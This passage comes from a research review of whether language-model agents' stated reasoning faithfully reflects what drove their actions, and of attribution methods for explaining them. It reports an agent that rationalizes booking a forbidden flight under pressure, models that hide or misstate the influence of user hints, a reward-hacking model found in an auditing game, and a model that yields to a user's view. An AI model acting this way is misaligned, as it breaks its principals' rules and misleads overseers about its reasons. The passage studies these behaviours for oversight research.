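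The study provides weaker evidence that the cues caused the answers. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had taken no firm side without the cue. Even in those cases, answers matched the user's preference only 43% to 58% of the time, and with two sides to choose from, some matches were probably coincidence. If cues from tools also had less effect, part of the gap would be due to models correctly leaving out cues that hadn't influenced them.

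### Contradictions without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted cues. It asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction.

One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. With the places reversed, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those runs, its reasoning was that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased toward "no"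 and produced a reason to fit. In other pairs, models changed the facts, such as by giving the same film different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned toward yes or toward no across all similar questions.
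- The question it did worse on was the one where that lean gave the wrong answer.

GPT-4o mini failed on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget, on 0.04% (two pairs).

These pairs don't prove that the lean came before the reasoning. The order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from those facts to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because they could detect some of the lean in a model's internal states before it wrote any reasoning.

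### Agents whose goal conflicts with a rule

An agent that can finish its task only by breaking a rule may also have a motive to give a good-sounding reason. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, built such conflicts into travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical scenario. Under high pressure, GPT-4o passed 55% of rule checks, down from 71%, and reached its goal in 69% of tasks, up from 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell further, from 69% to 47%, and it also reached its goal less often.

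In one case, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9:00 under a policy against booking flights. The fastest train it found would arrive five hours late. After more searching, it wrote that the policy "leads to failure" and that, given the urgency, it would book a flight as an exception. When the researchers removed the urgent wording, the agent again found no train that would arrive on time, but it apologized and refused.

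Jiang and Tang describe this as a shift from reasoning to rationalization. To measure it, they had GPT-4o score the agents' reasoning, with up to 5 points for acknowledging a rule and then arguing for overriding it. Scores ranged from 1.6 for Qwen3-8B to 4.6 for GPT-4o itself. Each model has one score rather than separate scores for low and high pressure, so the evidence that explanations changed as pressure rose is the Tokyo case, not these scores.

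The score also doesn't measure whether a stated reason caused the action. Testing that would have required altering the reasoning and letting the agent continue. In the Tokyo case, the agent gave urgency as its reason, and the comparison without urgent wording suggests that urgency did tip the decision. The stated reason may therefore be accurate even if it doesn't justify the action. A high score can mean that the agent openly admitted breaking the rule, which an auditor should prefer to breaking it without comment.

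### Attempts to make explanations more faithful

*Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) uses measured influence to correct the model's explanation. An attribution method first produces a heatmap of how much each input token mattered to the decision. While the model writes its explanation, the software adjusts its attention according to the heatmap. The method needs no training. *Faithful Serum* reports significantly more faithful explanations across several models and benchmarks, but an explanation can't be more accurate than the heatmap used to correct it.

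Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to state what influenced its answers. The model answers each question twice, once with a cue and once without. A second model reads the reasoning from the run with the cue and predicts the first model's answer in the run without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly. Training then favors reasoning that led to a correct prediction over reasoning that didn't.

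In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and says they don't think it was. After training, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still told the user what they wanted to hear. The training rewards the model for admitting an influence but not for resisting it.

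With planted cues, the gain was about 35 points. With ordinary related questions written by a language model, it was about 2. The two numbers are on different scales. The 35 points refer to

G-mean = √(share of influenced runs caught × share of uninfluenced runs cleared),

which is zero for a monitor that never reports a cue, however many honest runs it clears. The 2 points are plain accuracy at predicting answers. Even allowing for that, the improvement on ordinary questions was small, and on two of the four datasets it came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning.

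The skill carried over to cues the model had not seen in training, but hardly at all to cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. The G-mean of a large Qwen model rose from 53% to 57% on cues against an option, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favor of one. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and ordinary questions. A developer who trained an agent this way and then tested it with similar hints would greatly overestimate how well the training had worked.

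### Are the hints too artificial?

Hase and Potts call their own cues "somewhat artificial". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that a model can take in a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in its reasoning. METR gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue required counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue, METR found only three in which it may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern across 11 models.

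METR also built a detector that could usually identify from the reasoning whether the model had used a clue, even without an explicit statement that it had. The detector flagged 99.3% of such runs and correctly did not flag 96.2% of the others.

This is good evidence that an agent would struggle to hide a complicated plan. It is less reassuring about attribution, because many of the things that sway an agent are as simple as the hints. An agent doesn't need to reason step by step to be swayed by a name on a job application or a stored note that refunds score well. These influences may also be harder to detect, because an agent can make a plausible case for hiring almost anyone, whereas a correct answer to a mathematics problem too hard for the model looks suspicious without a derivation.

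Testing realistic decisions is the best answer to the criticism that such experiments are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest features that might sway decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, then tested which ones made a statistically significant difference without appearing as a justification in the reasoning. Across seven models, they found such effects for gender, race and religion, as well as for Spanish fluency and formal writing. Karvonen and colleagues also test realistic cases, by editing real users' prompts.

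Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how the hint tests are scored, because an explanation that leaves something out may be incomplete without being false. They sampled many explanations per question from small models and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, the rate for Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% for the professor hint, but extra samples hardly helped for metadata tags and black squares. Even the higher rate doesn't help a user who gets only one explanation. They also found that reasoning that never mentions the hint can still carry part of its effect, for example by weighing the evidence in the hinted option's favor. Such reasoning does contribute to the answer, but a reader can't tell from it that the hint played a part.

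### Informative on average, wrong about one case

Much of the difference between these results and the earlier finding that explanations help predict a model's answers, measured by Normalized Simulatability Gain, comes from which cases researchers count. Planted-hint tests count only runs where the hint changed the answer. In Young's experiment, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in 30% of those runs, but those failures made up only about 10% of all runs with a text hint. In most of the others, the hint had made no difference, so there was nothing to disclose.

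Suppose the airline agent handles 100 cancellations and always explains that it cancels bookings less than 24 hours old. In 95 cases, that rule determines its decision. In the other five, the booking is older, and the agent cancels because the passenger sounds angry. Someone who relies on the explanation will correctly predict 95 of the 100 decisions. But passengers and auditors will mostly ask for reasons in unusual cases like the other five, where the explanation is wrong.

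## Can counterfactual experiments or internal readings settle why a model acted?

An agent's explanation is least reliable in the unusual cases that people most want explained. An investigator can instead change part of the prompt and see whether the agent still acts the same way, or look inside the model while it acts. Karvonen and colleagues ran thousands of investigations based on prompt changes and used the results to check whether three tools for looking inside a model add anything.

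### Editing the prompt and running it again

Their method is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. The software gives a model a prompt, usually from a real user's chat, and collects 30 responses.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior. If it finds some, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single response. The question then stays fixed.
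3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the software collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how many show the behavior. A thorough investigation includes 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations that score highly.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies "max" by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed the function returns 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, 1 of 30 responses had the error.

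Further edits tested other explanations. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter does lowered the rate only to 73%. With the names "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. The error therefore seems to depend on names that suggest the limits of a range.

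The method also works on tool calls. In one case, a model made up a file name for a tool call, and the investigator traced this to an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

Even without a planted hint, the experiments can expose a wrong stated reason. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

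A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model, and a shorter one with ten responses per edit costs about $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study. The open model Qwen3.5-397B carried out successful investigations for less than a tenth of what Opus cost.

### What a prompt edit leaves open

The randomNum experiments show that the parameter names led Gemma to the wrong range, but not how. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured rates as ground truth, because they expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

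As with planted hints, when an edit has only a moderate effect, the change in rates is weak evidence of why the model acted in any single run, because some of the original responses would have shown the behavior anyway.

Rare behavior is even harder to test. CHIVE skips any behavior that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, because random variation would hide the effect of an edit. If an airline's agent wrongly cancels one booking in a thousand, engineers would need thousands of reruns to tell whether an edit helped, unless they first found a prompt that triggers the mistake more often.

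Some possible causes are also hard to remove from a prompt. For example, a model may behave well because it classifies the prompt as a likely test. An engineer can make the prompt more realistic, but this changes other things that might affect the behavior. Such cases are the main reason to want a tool that reads this classification directly from the model's internal state.

### Three tools for reading a model's internal state

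As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer to the next. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn activations into something a person can read.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Each feature tends to be active on texts with something in common, so a language model can label it by reading examples. The output for a token is a list of labels, such as the names of topics or grammatical patterns.

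An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations. An investigator might give it the activations from part of a conversation and ask what the model being studied is trying to do. The question can influence the oracle's answer, which may be plausible but have little to do with the activations.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the other uses only *z* to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes the average of

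‖*h* − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, so a description does well if it contains what the second copy needs to rebuild the activation.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they do contain false details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't include it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than specific claims, and that claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more accurate than those that didn't. They could check accuracy only for claims about the text, so these patterns may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

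### No improvement over reading the transcript

To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the CHIVE experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 points or less. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without tools or with up to five uses of one tool.

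The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
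| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help Opus 4.8 make predictions about Qwen3-8B, whether or not Qwen reasoned before answering. Allowing more tool calls or showing more tokens made no difference.

The tools changed the predictors' answers, but the good and bad changes roughly canceled out. In one of the good cases, Gemma had recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that stressing the need for natural-language replies would change this recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly became more doubtful that the edit would matter.

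In one of the bad cases, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers on Twitch set. Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that the default didn't matter. Without the descriptions, the predictor had correctly identified that the name appeared in the prompt only as that default.

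### Why the tools do better on specially trained models

These tools have worked in "auditing games", where researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or goal and an auditor tries to find it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor model with natural-language autoencoders found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors without them found it in under 3%.

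Karvonen and colleagues think the difference lies in what the auditor has to find. A habit added by narrow training often appears in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is already in the prompt, so the auditor has to find which part of the prompt led to the behavior, and the tools rarely reveal this. The natural-language autoencoder's output named the edited feature as the cause of the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%).

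The relationship may be present in the activations in a form these tools can't represent, or finding it may require tracing the connections between parts of the model. The experiment can't show which. Predictors were also only allowed to read activations, not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The null result therefore doesn't cover methods that intervene inside the model.

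### Training a model to predict its own behavior

Karvonen and colleagues also used the CHIVE results as training data. After a model responded to a prompt, they showed it one of the claims about an edit and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on its own investigations.

Both models improved at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't seen, including edits to transcripts from an automated safety-testing tool that wasn't a source of training data. They scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training. They also got better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although the training hadn't targeted hints.

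The improvement on hints was uneven. One test used posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, each followed by the user's own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Qwen3.5-397B wrongly flagged none but identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

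The models don't seem to have learned this by inspecting themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the behavior as well as the model the data described. A company could therefore train a separate model to predict its agent's behavior without losing accuracy, at least for models like these.

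Someone who already suspects a cause can test it by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it might name a cause nobody had considered. Training on the investigators' full explanations gave mixed results. In explaining its answers, Qwen3.5-397B became better at citing the hint only when the hint had mattered, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On the posts about bad behavior, its explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of cases where it hadn't.

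On ordinary prompts, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. The untrained models' explanations didn't help. These results are much worse than those Mayne and colleagues found for medical and income predictions, perhaps because a prediction based on a neat list of patient features is easier to explain than an odd mistake in a long conversation.

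### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the steps inside a model that lead from a prompt to the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a substitute for part of the model, replacing neurons that each do many unrelated jobs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, the graph connected the active features by how strongly each affected the others. They then removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

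The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Researchers test it by suppressing or activating a group of features in the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph included a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

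They used the same approach to check a written chain of thought. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and gotten 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, and arrived at 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division made Claude less likely to write 0.8, which supports the conclusion that it had worked backwards.

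The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer, and Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. Changing the suggestion would have been enough to show that it mattered in the harder problem, but only the graph revealed the hidden division, which the written reasoning misrepresented.

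The graph still didn't explain why Claude used the hint. The method copies Claude's attention patterns without tracing what produced them. That is a serious gap for attribution, since which document a model relies on may depend largely on attention.

### From a few hours to a few cents

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in these the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding one prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. An agent's context can be thousands of times longer.

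*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) has since automated much of this work by having GPT-5 mini label the features and sort them into groups, at a cost of about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph. GPT-5 mini found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing the features it had grouped made the right answer less likely, so the groups affected the output.

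That study used a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and the labels were too coarse to explain how it does arithmetic. Patel and colleagues also labeled 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and had a model pick the ten most promising. They found two of those ten interesting. Labels that are easy to produce let researchers search many graphs, but a person still has to decide which ones matter.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process on Llama 3.1 8B, from finding the important neurons to describing what each group does. The program groups neurons that respond to the same input words and push the output in the same direction. It reproduced the Dallas result and found groups of neurons behind a prompt trick that gets the model to give harmful medical advice. Adjusting those groups changed the behavior. But this method also doesn't trace how the model's attention patterns are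 formed.

In a 2026 experiment closer to an agent's work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Readings from natural-language autoencoders suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this: features for a number ending in 91, which the model computed while reading the question, contributed more to the answer than features from the tool's result.

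A log would have recorded that the tool returned 492 and the agent answered 491, but not where the 491 came from. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause wasn't hard to guess. Given only a description of the behavior, two older Claude models named the cause as their first guess in all 20 attempts. The graph added evidence that the guess was right.

### Information the agent has but doesn't act on

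Finding a fact in a model's activations doesn't show that the fact affected what the model did. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b in a simple maze drawn as text. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole 9-by-9 grid, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The study covers 200 runs with 3,194 moves.

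The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its activations. They also estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is

max over *a*′ of E[value after move *a*′] − E[value after the chosen move],

where E is the average over the positions the probes consider possible. If the best move is worth 2.0 on average and the agent picks one worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. A large gap means that the agent's move doesn't fit what it seems to know and want.

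The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the agent to move without reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes were less certain about the agent's position after the reasoning, so reasoning seems to have brought the agent's moves closer to its preferences without giving it a clearer picture of the maze. The exact sizes of the gaps may be unreliable, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

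The agent's direct reports support the same conclusion. In three cases, it moved in a direction that it correctly said, in a separate query, was blocked by a wall. In the runs where the researchers also asked about the maze, its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but its answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the agent by editing its activations. They chose activations near the end of the reasoning, where a probe could tell how firmly the agent had decided. Pushing these activations toward a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations in that part of the reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8% of the time. An edit at another layer or of another kind might have worked, so these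 failures don't prove that the agent ignored the information the probe detected.

Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave the agent reasoning from a different decision, it gave the move that went with that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that recommended the agent's second choice always changed its preference if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5% of cases if that probability was above 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases.

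In this maze, the written reasoning was a better place to intervene than the activations the researchers chose. But when the reasoning explicitly stated a choice, the agent's preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier. An auditor who treats that statement as the moment of decision would look for the cause in the wrong part of the reasoning.

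## Is there a single right answer about which source mattered?

An engineer could know exactly how likely an answer is given each combination of documents in the context and still be unable to say which document mattered, even with only two documents.

Suppose an airline's manual and its help page both say that passengers can cancel free of charge within 24 hours, and a passenger asks a model about the deadline. Suppose also that the model answers "24 hours" with a probability of 0.95 if its context contains either document or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither.

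Deleting the manual leaves the probability at 0.95, so leave-one-out gives the manual a score of 0. The help page also gets 0, although the two documents together raised the probability by 0.90. Trinh and colleagues used leave-one-out to detect answers from memory, and their rule labeled every passage as something the model already knew if no passage had a positive score. Here, that rule would wrongly label the 24-hour deadline as something the model learned in training.

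### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which TracLLM adapts, averages how much a document adds over every order in which the documents could arrive. Game theorists use it to divide a group's winnings among its members. For document *i* out of *n*, it is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*) ].

The sum runs over every set *R* of documents other than *i*, where |*R*| is the number of documents in the set and *v*(*R*) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only those documents. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the documents in which exactly those in *R* come before *i*.

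Two documents can be added in two orders. The manual raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95 if it is added first and has no effect if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of 0.90 and 0, which is 0.45. The help page's value is also 0.45. The two values add up to the total effect of 0.90, as Shapley values always do. But the number of possible sets of documents doubles with each document, so 20 documents require over a million probabilities, and practical methods have to estimate the values from a sample.

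ContextCite fits a linear model to logits instead. The logit of 0.95 is 2.94 and the logit of 0.05 is −2.94. The best linear fit to all four combinations, leaving out ContextCite's penalty on nonzero weights, is

predicted logit = −1.47 + 2.94 × (manual present) + 2.94 × (help page present).

This finds both documents, but it wrongly predicts that deleting one of them will lower the logit by 2.94, which would take its predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.81. The real probability stays at 0.95 when either document is deleted.

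### When the model needs both documents

Now suppose the manual says only that economy tickets follow the standard rule, and the help page says that the standard rule is 24 hours. The answer has a probability of 0.95 if the model sees both documents and 0.05 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of 0.90. These scores can't be shares of the credit, because they add up to 1.80, twice the total effect.

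| Score for each document | Either document is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.90 |
| Each document alone | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weight in the linear fit | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The Shapley value and the linear fit identify both documents in each case, but their scores don't differ between the two cases, so a developer who sees only "0.45" can't tell whether deleting the help page would change the answer.

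Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linear fits to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking the fit against held-out ablations, for example with the linear datamodeling score, which compares only rankings. Over the four combinations here, the score is 0.82 in both cases, which looks good even though the prediction about deleting one document is wrong. A developer who cares about a particular deletion should test it directly.

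### How often facts have copies

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in two benchmarks for answering questions about long documents. In 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark and 28% in the other, a required fact had a full copy outside the passages that the benchmark lists as evidence. A language model did the labeling, and a check by two people suggested that the true rates are closer to a third. Copies were most common in documents that restate their own findings, such as financial reports.

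The researchers then gave four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, six-page extracts that contained a fact and at least one copy of it. When they covered only the listed evidence, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering one place would therefore not have shown that the answer depended on the fact. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because the relevant fact had copies.

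ContextCite found the copies but split the credit among them. The listed evidence received about a third of the score it got without a copy, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. A developer who looked at only the top five sources would often have missed it.

### How much credit a copy deserves

Researchers disagree about how to score a duplicated source even when they know exactly what the model does. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a source should get credit only for information the rest of the context lacks. Otherwise, three copies of one claim can look like three independent sources that agree. Under their definition, exact duplicates all score zero. Yet in their own example, where two people give the same directions to a café, they say the explanation should mainly credit the first person.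 Their formula can't do that because it gives identical statements the same score.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires equal credit for identical contributors and criticizes leave-one-out for giving them none. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among the sources of a search answer, gives more to the source that supports a point better. It counts only the highest support score for each point and uses Shapley values to split that score among the sources. If the manual supports the 24-hour rule with a score of 0.9 and the help page with 0.6, the manual gets 0.6 and the help page 0.3. These scores measure support, not influence on the model, but the same choice about how to divide credit arises for both.

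When either document alone is enough, philosophers call the case overdetermination. Their usual example is two marksmen who fire at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed the victim on its own. If a shot counts as a cause only when the victim would have survived without it, then neither marksman caused the death, which few people accept. One alternative from legal theory counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough for the outcome. The manual and the help page both pass this test, whether the model needs both or only one. The test is therefore useful for finding everything that could have contributed, but poor for predicting the effect of deleting one document.

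A related case is preemption, where the first marksman's bullet kills the victim before the second's arrives. Only the first marksman killed the victim, although the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, the model might have copied "24 hours" from the manual and ignored the help page, which it would have used only if the manual were missing. All four probabilities would be the same as before. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that covering either copy or both in their own experiments can't show which one the model read. Finding that out requires evidence from inside the model.

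### What it means to remove a source

Deleting text can change the meaning of the text that stays. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The deletion removes one fact and changes another, and the attribution score combines the two effects.

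A placeholder avoids this, but the model may not treat it as missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask marker and claims that this removes their meaning without adding anything artificial. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes that claim only for models trained to fill in masked words, which learn to treat the marker as missing information. Ordinary language models have no such training, and blank or padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs to them. The second position is more convincing for most agents because they run on ordinary language models.

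How a test removes inputs can even decide which attribution method looks best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves this for linear models. In the model 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 10, so *b* matters more. If we instead add the same amount of noise to each input, *a* moves the output three times as much as *b*. A test will therefore favor attribution methods that rank *b* first if it uses zeros, or *a* first if it uses noise.

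Scores also depend on how much text counts as one source. If a paragraph states the 24-hour rule twice, in separate sentences, leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0 and the paragraph 0.90. Liu and colleagues found that paragraph scores closely matched the sum of sentence scores in tests of AttriBoT on HotpotQA, so this mismatch may be rare in some kinds of text. It is probably more common in an agent's history, where tool results, notes and summaries repeat one another.

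Someone also has to choose which part of the output to explain. A response might say that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can calculate it from the sentence it has just written. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect claims made from memory by comparing the model's predictions with and without the documents. The score was 0.79 when they looked only at the disputed date, where 0.5 is chance. Similar comparisons over the whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70, presumably because most of the other words would have been the same whatever the date's source.

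Finally, a context with half of its sentences missing may be unlike anything the model normally reads, so the model's behavior on it may reveal little about its behavior on the full text. One remedy is to replace the missing part with text that would realistically accompany the rest. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that this gives the same Shapley values as drawing a replacement at random, without regard to the rest, only when the inputs are independent of one another. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) observes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap, so they usually aren't independent. A realistic replacement for the help page would therefore probably mention the 24-hour rule again.

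### How much the methods disagree

Data scientists encountered these disagreements before language models were widely used. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan denial in which one method showed a bankruptcy counting toward the denial and another showed it counting against. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

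*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared two attribution methods on a language model's answers to 10,880 commonsense questions. One was LIME, which ContextCite extends, and the other was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. The two methods ranked the same word as most important only about 20% of the time, although their top three words overlapped by about 60%. Methods that trace outputs to training data also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found almost no correlation between scores from gradient-based methods and scores from methods that compare texts by meaning.

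When two attribution methods disagree about which source mattered, both may be working correctly. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct, because each measures importance under different assumptions. Disagreement is evidence of an error only when both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, such as when a fast approximation of leave-one-out differs from the exact calculation.

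### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model will respond to a change in its input. The main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
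- The method is linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get by itself.

SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

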